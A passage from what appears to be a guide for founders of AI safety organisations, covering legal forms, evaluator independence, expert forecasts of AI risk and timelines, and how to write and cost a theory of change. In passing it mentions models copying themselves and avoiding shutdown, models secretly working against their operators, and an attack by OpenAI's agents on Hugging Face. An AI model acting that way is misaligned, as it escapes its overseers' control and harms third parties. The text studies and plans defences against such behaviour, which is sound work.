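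Before incorporating, a founder can list the features that matter for severe risks and ask likely customers which ones they would pay for. If customers would pay only for other features, the company will need either donations for its safety work or enough profit and freedom from investors to fund that work itself.

### Selling to labs

Frontier labs have the money to buy safety services, and their models are the ones for which those services matter most. Manifund names Apollo Research, Goodfire and Gray Swan as organisations that sell such services to labs or to companies that use AI. It also advises watchdogs to avoid lab money, but this advice is hard to apply to evaluators, who may work for a lab on one project and act as watchdogs on the next.

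If a lab hires outsiders to find weaknesses that it intends to fix, it wants to hear bad news, and the fee does little harm. When a regulator or the public relies on the verdict, the lab may prefer good news, and it chooses the evaluator, can decline to renew the contract and may control what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator can favor the lab without lying, by accepting too short a deadline, skipping a test the lab dislikes or wording a finding gently.

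Working for free removes only part of the conflict of interest. An evaluator still needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model, and the lab can withdraw access as easily as it can cancel a contract. Some precautions help whether or not the evaluator is paid, such as a written right to publish and a rule that staff who judge a lab's models can't own its shares. A paid evaluator can also ask for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and limit how much of its income comes from any one lab.

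Another option is to find a customer other than the model's developer who needs the evaluation results, such as a government. Manifund lists METR, which evaluates frontier models, among organisations with government contracts. A government isn't selling the model, though it may have its own reasons to prefer a particular result.

### Charities

The legal form determines who can stop an organisation from abandoning its mission. This section covers American legal forms because most of the organisations in this debate are American.

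A charity has directors but no owners. OpenAI, for example, began as a charity. Under its 2015 certificate of incorporation, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, OpenAI did not exist for anyone's private gain, its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI, and none of its income or assets could benefit a director or any other private person. A charity can still pay salaries and charge for services.

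The directors are the first people who can enforce the mission, because they can replace the chief executive. If the directors abandon the mission, the state attorney general can sue them. Donors and intended beneficiaries usually can't. Attorneys general give most small charities little attention, so for a group of five people the practical check is a grantmaker who can refuse to renew its funding.

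State attorneys general can be forceful when they do take an interest. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring plans and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. It can sell shares like any other company. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

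This duty is hard to enforce. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, explains that directors have met it if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Shareholders can sue over the mission only if they own a minimum stake, and Weiss knows of no such lawsuit in Delaware. TIME reported that the public has no obvious way to sue Anthropic's board for neglecting its mission. The right to enforce the mission therefore belongs mainly to shareholders, some of whom would profit if the company ignored it.

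A public benefit corporation gives directors some protection from shareholders who object to spending on safety. Weiss thinks directors rarely need it, because even in an ordinary company they can argue that unsafe products lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and tighter regulation. Courts seldom second-guess such decisions, and venture capitalists seldom sue founders, since a reputation for doing so would put off other founders they want to back. Manifund is only slightly more positive, calling the form "good but definitely not sufficient".

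Founders who want their mission to be enforceable have to give someone specific powers to enforce it. The charter might let an outside trust veto a sale of the company, or let a safety-minded investor veto the closure of a research programme. Delaware law permits such arrangements in ordinary companies too, although courts have not yet settled how much of a board's authority shareholders can take over.

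Anthropic gave such powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Weiss describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Weiss doubts that outside guardians will reliably protect the public, even with formal control, because they know less about the technology than the founders do. They also depend on whoever supplies the company's money and computing power, and may give way if the company would otherwise fail. According to Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in a Harvard Law paper that guardians may hurt investors and even bring about the opposite of what they intended, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk" after the ice-cream maker.

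An unusual structure makes it harder to raise money unless investors are already competing to invest. Venture capitalists meet dozens of founders for every investment they make, and Weiss thinks an unfamiliar legal form can be enough to make them decline. If they do invest, they may demand a lower share price in return for giving up control. A public benefit corporation is less of an obstacle than most alternatives because it closely resembles an ordinary company. A founder could reasonably choose it for the signal it gives to staff and investors, and put the real safeguards in the contracts.

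### A charity that controls a company

A charity can also own or control a company, so that investors pay for growth while the charity's board keeps the final say. OpenAI, the best-known case, announced in 2019 that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and set up a company under the nonprofit's control. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) summarises OpenAI's position as a claim that it couldn't achieve its charitable purpose without more private profit than tax exemption allows.

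The new company limited what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This was meant to weaken the incentive to put profit before safety, but Weiss shows that a cap can have the opposite effect.

In Weiss's example, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million, and either can veto a new safety feature. There is a 50% chance that the feature will raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance that its cost will lower the value to $90 million. On average, the company gains $5 million. A shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. A shareholder who can't receive more than $50 million gets $50 million if the value rises and $45 million if it falls, for an average of $47.5 million.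 That is $2.5 million less than without the feature, so they have a financial reason to veto it. A cap of $500 million wouldn't change what either shareholder receives.

Profit caps also do little to restrain an investor whose main interest isn't profit. A large technology company may invest mostly to get early access to a startup's models, and a cap won't make it more patient.

As OpenAI needed more money, investors gained bargaining power. In late 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control in exchange for a large shareholding. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. OpenAI revised it in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*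 reports that the profit caps are gone and that the Foundation, staff and investors all hold ordinary shares.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much control the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has kept over the company. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the resulting structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The campaign Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the Foundation can halt the release of a model and has the sole right to appoint the company's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) says a special share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its 26% stake. That stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

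These powers matter only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use them against the company. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* found that, a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. California had required the Foundation to add a director who wasn't on that board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

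Outsiders have had limited success in court. In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Variant's *AI Governance* notes that the suit failed because Musk filed it too late, so the court did not rule on whether the mission is binding.

In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which the state could also use against an ordinary company.

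OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but by September it had ruled out listing that year (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). A listing would bring in many more shareholders who expect a return. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different structures.

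The comparison with OpenAI may be too pessimistic for smaller organisations. A company that needs $2 million to start selling monitoring software isn't under the same pressure as one that needs billions for computing power. Founders can avoid some of OpenAI's difficulties by giving the charity a majority of directors who have no role or shares in the company. Combining a charity and a company still means two boards, two sets of accounts and careful records of who pays for what. It makes most sense when a product can support research that the charity will publish.

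### Spin-offs

In a spin-off, a nonprofit moves a product and some of its staff into a separate company. The nonprofit may keep shares, continue the work that has no customers, or close. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes an AI tool for researchers, both began as nonprofits and later spun off for-profit entities. According to Manifund, both said they did this to be able to scale up. Even rapid growth wouldn't show whether either does more for safety as a company.

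The nonprofit can't give its software, data or name to the founders' new company. Its property must be used for its charitable purpose, so the company should pay a fair price in cash, shares or licence fees. People with no stake in the company should negotiate for the nonprofit, because otherwise the founders would be on both sides of the deal.

A fair price can be very hard to agree on. Transformer reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's nonprofit should have received more than half of the new company's shares, because it was giving up a claim on potentially enormous future profits. People usually disagree less about the value of a prototype than about the value of a successful product, so nonprofits that expect to spin something off have a reason to do it early.

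After the spin-off, the attorney general can still supervise how the nonprofit uses the payment it receives. The company's mission depends on its own charter, directors and shareholders. The nonprofit has a say in that mission only if it keeps voting shares or puts conditions in the licence, such as a requirement that researchers can use the software for free.

It is easier to start as a company and give the work to a charity later than to start as a charity and move the work to a company, at least before outside investors have bought shares. Founders who already have a likely customer and don't need deductible donations may save trouble by incorporating as a company. Those who are less certain can begin under a fiscal sponsor, as long as they agree in writing who will own the code.

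### Choosing a form for five kinds of work

| Work | Who could pay | Risk in taking the money | Sensible starting form | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Labs, governments, companies that use AI | A lab that pays for a public verdict may influence it | Nonprofit if the public or a regulator will rely on the results | The client wants private help to find and fix faults, which a company can sell |
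| Basic research | Mostly donors and governments | Customers may want secrecy or quick applications | Nonprofit, perhaps inside a university | A finding becomes a product, which a spin-off could develop |
| Monitoring software | Companies that use AI agents, labs | Customers may pay only for protection from present harms | Public benefit corporation with safety powers written into its contracts | Customers won't pay for the features that matter for severe risks |
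| Policy advocacy | Donors | Corporate funders may want weaker rules | Charity for research and public education | Lobbying is the main work, which calls for a separate nonprofit whose donors get no deduction |
| Training | Students, employers, donors | Fees exclude some good applicants, and employers may steer graduates towards their own jobs | Nonprofit that charges those who can afford it | Employers will pay for enough places to support a company, including for skills that matter to safety |

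## Writing a theory of change when experts disagree

Founders of an AI safety nonprofit have to write down how their work would make a catastrophe less likely. A bednet charity can take most of its assumptions from published trials, but an AI safety founder has to choose among expert estimates of the danger that can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. That choice can determine whether a plan looks urgent or pointless.

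### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that it surveys monthly about AI. In 2025, 277 experts answered LEAP's *Wave 2*: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Institute also surveyed 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, mainly political and economic ones.

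In 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes AI in the slow scenario as a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario as able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table shows both sets of forecasts alongside some other groups' answers.

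| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Year by which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
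| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| The same attendees | Year by which there is a 50% chance of AI that can fully automate more than 90% of 2025's jobs | Median 2033 |
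| Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Middle 90% of answers from about one in a million to 37% |

The spread of the forecasts matters more to a founder than any of the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts. The answers also depend on who is asked. People who already worry about existential risk expect AGI 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts do, although the two groups used different definitions.

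### What the question wording does

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The 2050 date is conditional on that agreement. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the survey does not support quoting 2050 as the point where AGI becomes more likely than not.

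The Institute asked panellists what share of their fellow panellists would choose each of three scenarios for 2030 as closest to reality. It first mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then changed the report after critics objected. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

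Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% if the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million if it asked for a "1 in X" chance.

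Founders need to define an event and estimate its probability themselves instead of copying a survey median into their plan. The surveys are useful mainly for showing how unusual the founders' estimate is.

### Why a long debate changed few minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to test whether long debate would bring the views of AI sceptics and worried experts closer. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute defined existential catastrophe strictly, as human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million.

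Neither group moved much towards the other. The Institute also had them look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

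The two groups disagreed much less when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics thought AI could do serious harm. But they started from how rarely anything has threatened the whole species and how slowly societies usually change, and wanted strong evidence before expecting an exception this century. The worried group started from what an AI system might do if it were more capable than people and had different aims.

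LEAP's forecasters divided in a similar way in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts probably won't agree by 2030, so it is more useful for a founder to find out which disagreements would change the plan than to wait for agreement.

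### How soon

Whether slow work is worth starting depends on when AGI arrives. A programme whose graduates need six years to become useful is reasonable if AGI arrives in 2050 but nearly useless if it arrives in 2028.

Recent evidence has shifted this dispute more than the others, and much of that evidence comes from METR. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The original estimate was a doubling about every seven months, according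 to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the old one.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

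AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured just over 3 hours in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in most of the forecasts he checked. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

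METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This substantially changed some forecasters' views. Even the most aggressive model from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they forecast that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

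Sceptics reply that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam puts the horizon for real work at 80% success at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's own update also reports poor results on work that needs judgment. Its staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

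Forecasts of slow progress in coding and mathematics have been wrong. We don't yet know whether AI will improve as quickly at choosing research directions, and much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts depends on this. LEAP's 2050 median also predates the November results. A plan that would be useful only after 2035 now needs an explicit argument for why there will be time.

### How likely

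Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, but the sceptics in the 2023 debate mostly doubted that capable systems would destroy humanity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The group's median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take the group seriously on timing, but it is only weak evidence about extinction.

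For someone who accepts the LEAP medians, though, speed does affect risk. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and a founder raises their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75%. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 doubles, from 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% in both cases has no reason to change that estimate.

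Some experts' estimates are far above these medians. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically losing control of AI "in the very near term". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by November Christiano thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

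Founders often don't need to resolve the most discussed dispute, which is over the probability of catastrophe. The probability matters when they choose between working on AI safety and working on malaria. But if two projects would reduce the same risk by different fractions, a tenfold increase in its probability makes both ten times as valuable and doesn't change which is better.

### By what route

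How founders expect AI to cause a disaster determines what their organisation tests for and whom it has to persuade. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But "catastrophe" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

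These figures support work on cyberattacks and infrastructure. A founder who wants to prevent extinction can't use them as evidence, because a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity may have quite different causes. But the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gave people who fear loss of control a real case to cite, though a sceptic can call it a security failure that ordinary precautions would have prevented.

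### Technical work or policy, inside the labs or outside

Founders will hire researchers if they think labs would use better safety methods if they had them, or lawyers and campaigners if they think competition will push labs ahead regardless. Lifland and colleagues take the second view because they expect short timelines and think companies are not on track to align AI systems in time. They want an industry-wide pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already moved from technical research to advocacy for similar reasons. But short timelines can also favour technical work, if AI systems can soon do much of the safety research themselves. The time-horizon results make the choice more urgent, but they don't show which approach is better.

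*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is useful to a campaigner looking for allies, but it doesn't show that a campaign would succeed.

Cooperation with labs divides people for a different reason. Labs control the models and have to act, but critics think that outsiders who help them may speed up the race or improve the labs' reputations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports both sides. METR saw internal evidence that no outsider could have gathered and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had at least secured the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings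 depended on them. A founder who plans to work with labs could ask for the same right before starting.

### Working backwards from the goal

Many founders write a theory of change by starting with an activity they already like, such as running workshops, and adding steps until they reach "lower risk". If the steps are vague enough, they can connect almost any activity to that outcome. Working backward from the outcome makes it harder to skip a step.

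1. Write the goal as an event that could fail to happen by a given date. "Safer AI" can't fail. "By the end of 2028, no frontier lab releases a model that can copy itself to other computers without safeguards against it" can.
2. Ask what has to happen immediately before that, then what has to happen before that, until the answer is something the founder could begin this month.
3. Name who must act at each link. "Policymakers" is too broad to phone. The official who drafts a regulator's testing rules is specific enough.
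4. State the assumption, which is usually a reason for that person to act.
5. Attach a probability that the link will hold if all the earlier ones have.
6. Record what observation would refute the assumption, and the date by which it should have appeared.

Founders are most likely to skip the last step, because it means they could be proved wrong in public, or at least in front of their board. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, offers an example of how to do it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range from about 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast with ten months left in the year and guessed over 100 hours instead. Because Cotra had written down a range, it was obvious from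 the new result that the forecast was too low.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours came from new tasks, so it isn't a clean test of either forecast. Founders who tie an assumption to a benchmark should record which version they mean and what they will use if someone replaces it.

### An organisation that tests for dangerous abilities

Suppose a nonprofit tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers and keep running without their operators. If it works backwards from the goal above, its theory of change has five links.

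| Link | Who must act | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test detects the ability | The nonprofit's engineers | A model that can do this in the world will also do it in the test | A model fails to copy itself in the test, and users later get it to do so |
| The lab allows the test before release | The lab's head of evaluations | Testing costs the lab little and protects it from embarrassment | Two labs refuse, or allow testing only after release |
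| Decision-makers believe the result | Lab executives or a regulator's technical staff | They trust the method even when the result is unwelcome | They dismiss a positive result that independent experts accept |
| The lab or regulator acts | The same executives, or the regulator's head | They will accept the cost of a delay | A lab confirms the result and releases the model unchanged |
| The action lowers the risk | The lab's security staff and its rivals | Safeguards hold, and no rival releases an equally capable model without them | Users get round the safeguards within weeks, or a rival releases such a model |

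If a theory of change has five steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵), so it will probably fail even though each step is likely to work.

Multiplying the estimates is correct if the founder followed step 5 and estimated each link assuming the earlier ones held. If they estimated each link separately, 17% is right only if the links are independent, and these probably aren't. A lab whose executives take the danger seriously is more likely to grant access, believe a bad result and act on it.

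Suppose there is an even chance that labs are serious about the danger. Each link has a 90% chance of holding if they are, and a 50% chance if they aren't. The average for each link is still 70%, but the chance that all five hold is now 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or about 31%. If the five links always held or failed together, it would be 70%.

Links can also work against each other. The more serious a finding is, the more money a lab loses by acting on it, so labs may prefer not to allow a test that is good at finding dangerous abilities. If the links conflict strongly enough, the whole chain can have almost no chance of succeeding even when each link separately has a 70% chance. A founder who finds a common cause behind several links should list it in the plan as a separate assumption and investigate it early.

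The chance of success also depends more on the weakest link than on the average. Four links at 90% and one at 25% give about a 16% chance, nearly the same as five at 70%. Raising the weak link to 50% doubles that chance, while raising any of the others to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Founders with an engineering background will be tempted to keep improving the test even when the weak link is that a regulator doesn't know their organization exists.

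Recent events help with the estimates. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed some forecasters' minds within days, but Naam objected that the public couldn't check evidence that Anthropic had redacted. So an evaluator with a good reputation can persuade some people without publishing the underlying data. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. That covers any such restriction by any of the three, so 70% looks high for the chance that a particular regulator will respond to a particular test. In June 2026 the US government did suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but only after their release. Labs sometimes act voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it held back an earlier model, Mythos.

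The 17% is only the chance that the chain holds, and converting it into risk reduced per dollar requires further estimates.

### Choosing between two rival views

Sometimes a founder can write a good theory of change for each of two plans but can't tell which view of the future is right. Suppose view 1 is that AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2028, and view 2 is that this won't happen before 2040. Plan A helps labs write emergency procedures for when it happens. It is worth 10 if view 1 is true and nothing if view 2 is true, because the procedures would be long out of date by the time they were needed. Plan B builds a system for reporting AI incidents and is worth 4 under either view.

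Plan A's expected value is 10 times the probability the founder gives view 1, so it exceeds 4 when that probability is above 40%. Two founders who put it at 45% and 95% should therefore make the same choice, and they don't need to resolve their disagreement first.

If view 1 has a 50% chance of being true, plan A is worth 5 on average and plan B is worth 4. If the founder could learn the truth first, they would choose A when view 1 was true and B when it wasn't, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Learning the truth is therefore worth up to 2, or 40% of plan A's average of 5, which is enough to justify some months of research or a small pilot.

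Real research is less reliable. If an investigation gives the right answer 80% of the time, the founder will be 80% confident in view 1 after a result that supports it and 20% confident after a result that doesn't. They would choose A in the first case, for 8, and B in the second, for 4. The average is 6, which is 1 more than they would expect without the investigation. If the investigation were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a discouraging result would leave the founder at 40%, where the plans are equal. Before paying for research, a founder can ask which result would make them change the plan. If they can't think of one, the research has no value for this decision.

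Information is worth most near the switching point. Perfect knowledge is worth 2.4 to a founder at 40% credence but only 0.4 to one at 90%. Delay reduces the gain from investigating. If both plans lose 20% of their value during the investigation, the average with perfect knowledge falls from 7 to 5.6, and the gain over starting plan A at once falls from 2 to 0.6. At a loss of about 29%, the gain disappears. If view 1 is true, a founder who studies the question until 2028 will finish too late to use the answer.

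Plan A would look worse if it did harm under view 2, perhaps by raising a false alarm that made officials less willing to listen. If it were worth −5 there instead of 0, the founder would need a credence above 60% in view 1 to prefer it.

### Three policies towards disagreement

Founders can act on their own view, choose plans that do fairly well under several views, or specialise and leave the alternatives to others in the field.

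Founders have several reasons to back their own view. Someone who has spent five years on model security may know things that no survey of economists and think-tank staff would reveal. People also work harder on a plan they believe in, and a founder who averages every expert's opinion may end up with a plan that nobody would have chosen. But most people who found an organisation to prevent a danger already thought the danger was large, so their confidence partly reflects who chooses to found such organisations. The 2023 debate is another reason for caution, because both groups were well informed and at least one of them must have been badly wrong.

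Plans that hold up under several views are safer in a year like 2026, when capable forecasters moved their dates by years within months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the same group was writing about 2027. An organisation that had built everything around one of those dates would have had to rebuild its plan twice, while the incident-reporting system would have needed no change. But at 50% credence, choosing plan B, the robust plan, means giving up 1 unit of expected value for a certain 4. Robust plans may also attract more founders, because nobody objects to them. And a plan is robust only against the views its author thought of.

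Leaving diversification to the field avoids that loss. One organisation can't run both a research group for 2028 and a training programme for 2045 well, but twenty organisations can divide the work. Each founder then looks for the best plan that others have neglected, which may rest on a view the founder thinks less likely. Suppose the first group to pursue plan A would be worth 10 if view 1 were true, and the second only 6 because it would repeat much of the same work. At 50% credence in view 1, the second group has an expected value of 3, so its founder should choose plan B, even though the two founders agree about everything.

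The weakness of this policy is that nobody may be diversifying the field's bets. Founders in AI safety read the same forecasts, attend the same meetings and apply to the same few grantmakers. If the 59 attendees of February's meeting are typical, founders who followed their own convictions would mostly plan for the early 2030s and put little effort into the possibility that LEAP's experts are right about 2050. A founder can check by asking a large grantmaker which views its current grantees are betting on.

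The third policy seems best for most founders, provided they do check, but they should make an exception for harm. A field can absorb twenty groups that are each useless under some view, but if one of them makes a catastrophe more likely, the other nineteen may not be able to undo it. When sensible people hold a view on which the plan does harm, the founder should give that view more weight than they would when choosing between two harmless projects.

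## Choosing projects by their expected effect on risk

With a theory of change, a founder can estimate the chance that a project will work as planned, but a likely success on a small part of the problem may be worth less than an unlikely success on a large part. While startup founders can compare projects by forecast revenue, founders of AI safety nonprofits can compare how much they expect each project to lower the probability of catastrophe per dollar, although most of these numbers are guesses.

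The usual unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often compare problems by their scale (how much harm they could do), tractability (how much of that harm extra work would prevent) and neglectedness (how little work people already do on them). With suitable definitions, the three multiply:

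Effect of a project = size of the risk × share of the risk removed by doubling the field's spending × the project's budget as a share of that spending

For example, a 10% risk is 100,000 microdooms. If the field spends $1 billion a year, and doubling that would remove a tenth of the risk, a $6 million project would remove about 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 60 microdooms. If the field already spent $2 billion, the same project would remove only 30.

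Neglectedness can change quickly. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) estimated that one more career would avert 49 microdooms, assuming that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. A logarithmic curve gives that estimate if about 350 people already work in the field. By 2026 the field had around 2,000 people, according to *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*. At that size, the same curve gives fewer than 9 microdooms averted per additional career.

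Funding has grown too. Judging by figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $177 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over $60 million in all of 2025. Spending on AI safety is still small next to what some economists recommend. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises a paper by Charles Jones, who concluded that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or about $290 billion, on the risk each year.

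### Estimating one project

A back-of-the-envelope estimate, or BOTEC, starts from the project instead of the field. For example, a nonprofit might want $6 million to build a method for detecting when an AI model is secretly working against its operators. Its founder makes five guesses, assuming for each one that the earlier conditions hold.

| Input | Guess | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is of the relevant kind | 0.5 | Models that deceive their operators turn out to be a serious danger |
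| The work succeeds | 0.2 | The method detects deception in the models that matter |
| It is adopted | 0.3 | The labs that build those models use it |
| Risk removed if adopted | 0.005 | The probability of catastrophe falls by half a percentage point |
| No one else would have done it | 0.4 | Without the nonprofit, labs would not have had such a method in time |

The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.00006, or 60 microdooms. At $6 million, each microdoom costs $100,000. The field-wide calculation also gave 60 microdooms, but the inputs to both calculations are invented, so the match isn't evidence that either is right.

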